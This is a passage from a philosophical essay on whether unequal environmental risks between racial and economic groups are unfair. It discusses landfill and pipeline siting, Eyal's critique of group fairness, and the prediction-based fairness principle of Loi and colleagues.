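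President Joe Biden later added his own order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders*, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and Clinton's the next day. The revocations ended what E&E News calls a decades-old requirement that agencies consider how their decisions affect the health and surroundings of people of colour and low-income communities.

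In the *Federal Register*, Trump argues that preferences based on race and sex are illegal and undermine merit. His examples concern jobs, contracts, education and services, and the text does not mention pollution apart from the title of Clinton's order. He also told agencies to keep enforcing the civil rights laws.

An agency can count who lives near a landfill without giving anyone a preference, but that is harder to claim if it moves the landfill because of the neighbours' race. If it moved the landfill because the neighbours were poor or already had two others nearby, it would avoid the objection of racial preference and still help many of the same people.

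### What a group's share of risk can reveal

A group's share of a risk can be evidence about its members. A planner who knows that people of colour are about three times as likely to live near a hazardous site has a reason to check the water of a family of colour, if they know nothing else about the family. The evidence loses its value once someone has tested the water.

Unequal risk between groups can also be a sign of discrimination. One landfill in a mostly Black township is weak evidence, but hundreds of facilities that follow the same pattern are hard to explain by chance, and researchers can then check for explanations other than discrimination. A disparity may exist even when nobody intended it, as when student deferments kept richer men out of the draft.

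Finally, a new risk may come on top of other disadvantages. The United Church of Christ described communities that already suffered from unemployment, bad housing and poor health, and worried that companies would offer them jobs in return for accepting waste. A family that badly needs work may accept a danger that a richer family would refuse. Both the family and the company gain from the deal, but Hansson's requirement that people who run risks should get a fair share of the benefits gives a reason to object to it.

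In each of these explanations, the group's share matters because of something else, such as the danger to an individual, a biased decision or a person's poverty. The explanations leave open whether unequal risks between groups are ever unfair in themselves.

### Eyal's challenge

The philosopher Nir Eyal argues in *Against Fair Chances* that unequal risks between groups are not unfair in themselves. He asks whether a gap between rich and poor becomes more unfair when a racial minority is overrepresented among the poor. He also asks whether it is unfair to spend an entire HIV budget on prevention, which may save more lives per dollar but leaves infected patients without hope. Both questions assume that fairness can apply to how risks and prospects are distributed. Diamond and Broome accept this assumption, but Eyal holds that only what actually happens to people can be fair or unfair.

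Eyal does not conclude that governments should stop collecting figures on race. In *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014), he accepts that group inequalities can have bad effects and are often worth measuring, partly because they tend to go with extreme inequalities between individuals. For example, everyone who falls ill on the pipeline's southern route is already poor and ends up at 0.28, while about half of those who fall ill on the split route end up at 0.64. Someone who looks only at how individuals fare can therefore prefer the split route. If the neighbourhoods differ only in race, Eyal's view gives no reason of fairness to prefer either route.

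One argument in his favour is that a group's average risk may not match the risk any of its members faces. On the southern route, the poorer neighbourhood has an average risk of 0.2 percent, but 1,000 of its residents face 1 percent and the other 4,000 face none. A woman who lives at the far end of the neighbourhood, where there is no risk, is as safe as someone in the richer one. If the allocation is unfair to her, it must be for some reason other than the risk she faces.

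The argument is less convincing for the people beside the pipeline. Eyal's view also implies that the factory manager's secret draw among only the three agency workers distributed risk no less fairly than a draw among all ten would have. He can still criticise her for favouring the permanent staff. But suppose she left out the other seven only because she was using an old list. Nobody was biased, and one worker would have been burned either way. Many people would still say that the agency workers did not get a fair draw.

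The disagreement shrinks when the risk recurs. If the manager used the old list for every repair, the three agency workers would suffer all the burns, and Eyal could object to that result as strongly as Diamond could. Waste siting is closer to the repeated repairs than to a single draw, because some communities have received several facilities.

### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) take the opposite view from Eyal in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They consider decisions that rely on imperfect predictions, such as which defendants a court should convict or which children will need help. Some of these decisions will be wrong, so they ask whether the mistakes fall unfairly.

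The principle uses three quantities. U is the benefit or harm that the decision brings to a person. J is whatever justifies giving people different amounts of it, such as need or desert. G is the person's group, where only "socially salient" groups count, meaning those that affect how people treat one another in many areas of life. Race counts, but being born on an odd date does not. A procedure is fair only if, for every value j and any two groups g and g′,

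E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′).

People who are alike in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same expectations, whatever their group. Loi and colleagues present this as a necessary but not sufficient condition of fairness.

In the main example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Long, 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students each hand in a paper that deserves either an A or a B. A fallible grader marks the papers.

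| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved an A and got an A | 2 | 200 |
| Deserved an A but got a B | 100 | 1 |
| Deserved a B but got an A | 1 | 100 |
| Deserved a B and got a B | 200 | 2 |
| A grades that were correct | 67% | 67% |
| B grades that were correct | 67% | 67% |
| A papers that got an A | 2% | 99.5% |
| B papers that got an A | 0.5% | 98% |

The grades are equally reliable for both religions, a condition called *sufficiency* or equal predictive value. But Buddhists who write A papers almost never get an A, while Muslims who write A papers almost always do. The grader therefore fails *separation*, which requires equal error rates. Only a perfect grader could satisfy both conditions here, because 34 percent of the Buddhists' papers and 66 percent of the Muslims' deserve an A.

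Under the principle, the right condition depends on what the benefit is and what justifies it. Suppose a city gives cash to children to stop them leaving school early. The benefit is the cash, and it is justified if the child would otherwise leave. The principle therefore requires separation, meaning that Black and white children who would leave must have the same chance of getting the cash, and so must those who would stay. Separation also applies to the exam, where the benefit is the grade and the quality of the paper justifies it, so the grader is unfair.

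Now suppose a company tests amateur drivers and advises only the safer ones to race. If the benefit is surviving the race, and the company's advice is what gives a driver a claim to survive, then the principle requires sufficiency, meaning that drivers who get the same advice have the same chance of surviving, whatever their group. Loi and colleagues admit they picked an unusual moral theory to produce this result, and perhaps neither condition matches the principle for most decisions.

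The same question about J arises in siting landfills. If only the safety of the ground justifies a landfill's location, people who live on equally suitable ground should have equal expectations of getting one, whatever their race. A company that picks the cheapest suitable land and so puts most of its landfills in minority districts breaks this principle, even though it has not discriminated against anyone. If low prices do justify the choice, the same pattern may be fair. Researchers who control for property values before testing for an effect of race have implicitly accepted that cheap land is a good reason. A study can therefore find no discrimination and still leave open whether the siting is fair.

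The principle is less demanding than Broome's theory, which requires equal chances for each person with an equal claim. The split route satisfies the principle because the two neighbourhoods have the same average risk, although 1,000 people face a 1 percent risk and 9,000 face none. Broome would want the city to draw lots or spread the risk further. The badly mixed draft lottery of 1969 probably satisfies the principle too, because men born in December are not a socially salient group.

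That exemption needs a defence. Loi and colleagues ask readers to imagine courts that convict 30 percent of innocent Black men and 20 percent of innocent white men, and expect them to find this unfair even if race did not cause the difference. They do not try to prove that inequality between groups matters in itself, so Eyal can reply that the example is disturbing because innocent men are in prison and readers suspect bias. On his view, a court that wrongly convicted the same number of men, split evenly between the races, would have treated the prisoners no better.

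### Distrust and the same risk

So far the example has assumed that all the pipeline's neighbours respond to a 1 percent risk in the same way, but people who have reason to distrust the authorities may worry more. Suppose each person at risk worries on ten days a year in the richer neighbourhood and on twenty in the poorer one, where the city has broken promises before. The split route then causes 15,000 days of worry a year and the southern route 20,000, so felt uncertainty and group fairness now both favour the split route.

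Some evidence from Warren County suggests that people minded how the state had chosen their county, as well as the PCBs. WUNC (2022) reports that Ben Chavis, a civil rights activist arrested there, said in a documentary that it was "just unthinkable" that the state would pick this county out of a hundred. Residents also had little control, which can make a danger seem worse. Federal law gave the public a say in permits for other hazardous waste landfills but not for PCB landfills, though North Carolina held a hearing anyway.

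This evidence is weak on the main point. Hundreds of people risked arrest, so they clearly felt strongly, but the protest does not show how much of that feeling was worry about illness and how much was anger at injustice. White residents also took part, so the protest does not show that one race found the same risk harder to bear. A better test would give people identical information about a landfill, then tell some that officials had chosen the site by lottery and others that officials had chosen the place least able to object.

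Even if distrust increases worry, counting worry will not always protect the disadvantaged group. People don't worry about a danger they haven't heard of, as with the two districts that needed a water filter. The United Church of Christ thought that minorities were far more likely than other Americans to be exposed to hazardous waste without knowing it. If only the richer neighbourhood knew about the pipeline, a planner who considered only worry would choose the southern route.

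Residents' distress at being singled out can add to the harm of an unfair siting, but they may be wrong about how officials chose, so someone still has to check whether the siting was unfair. If North Carolina had been able to require either county to sell, a public lottery between Chatham and Warren would have shown the losing county's residents that the state had not singled them out.
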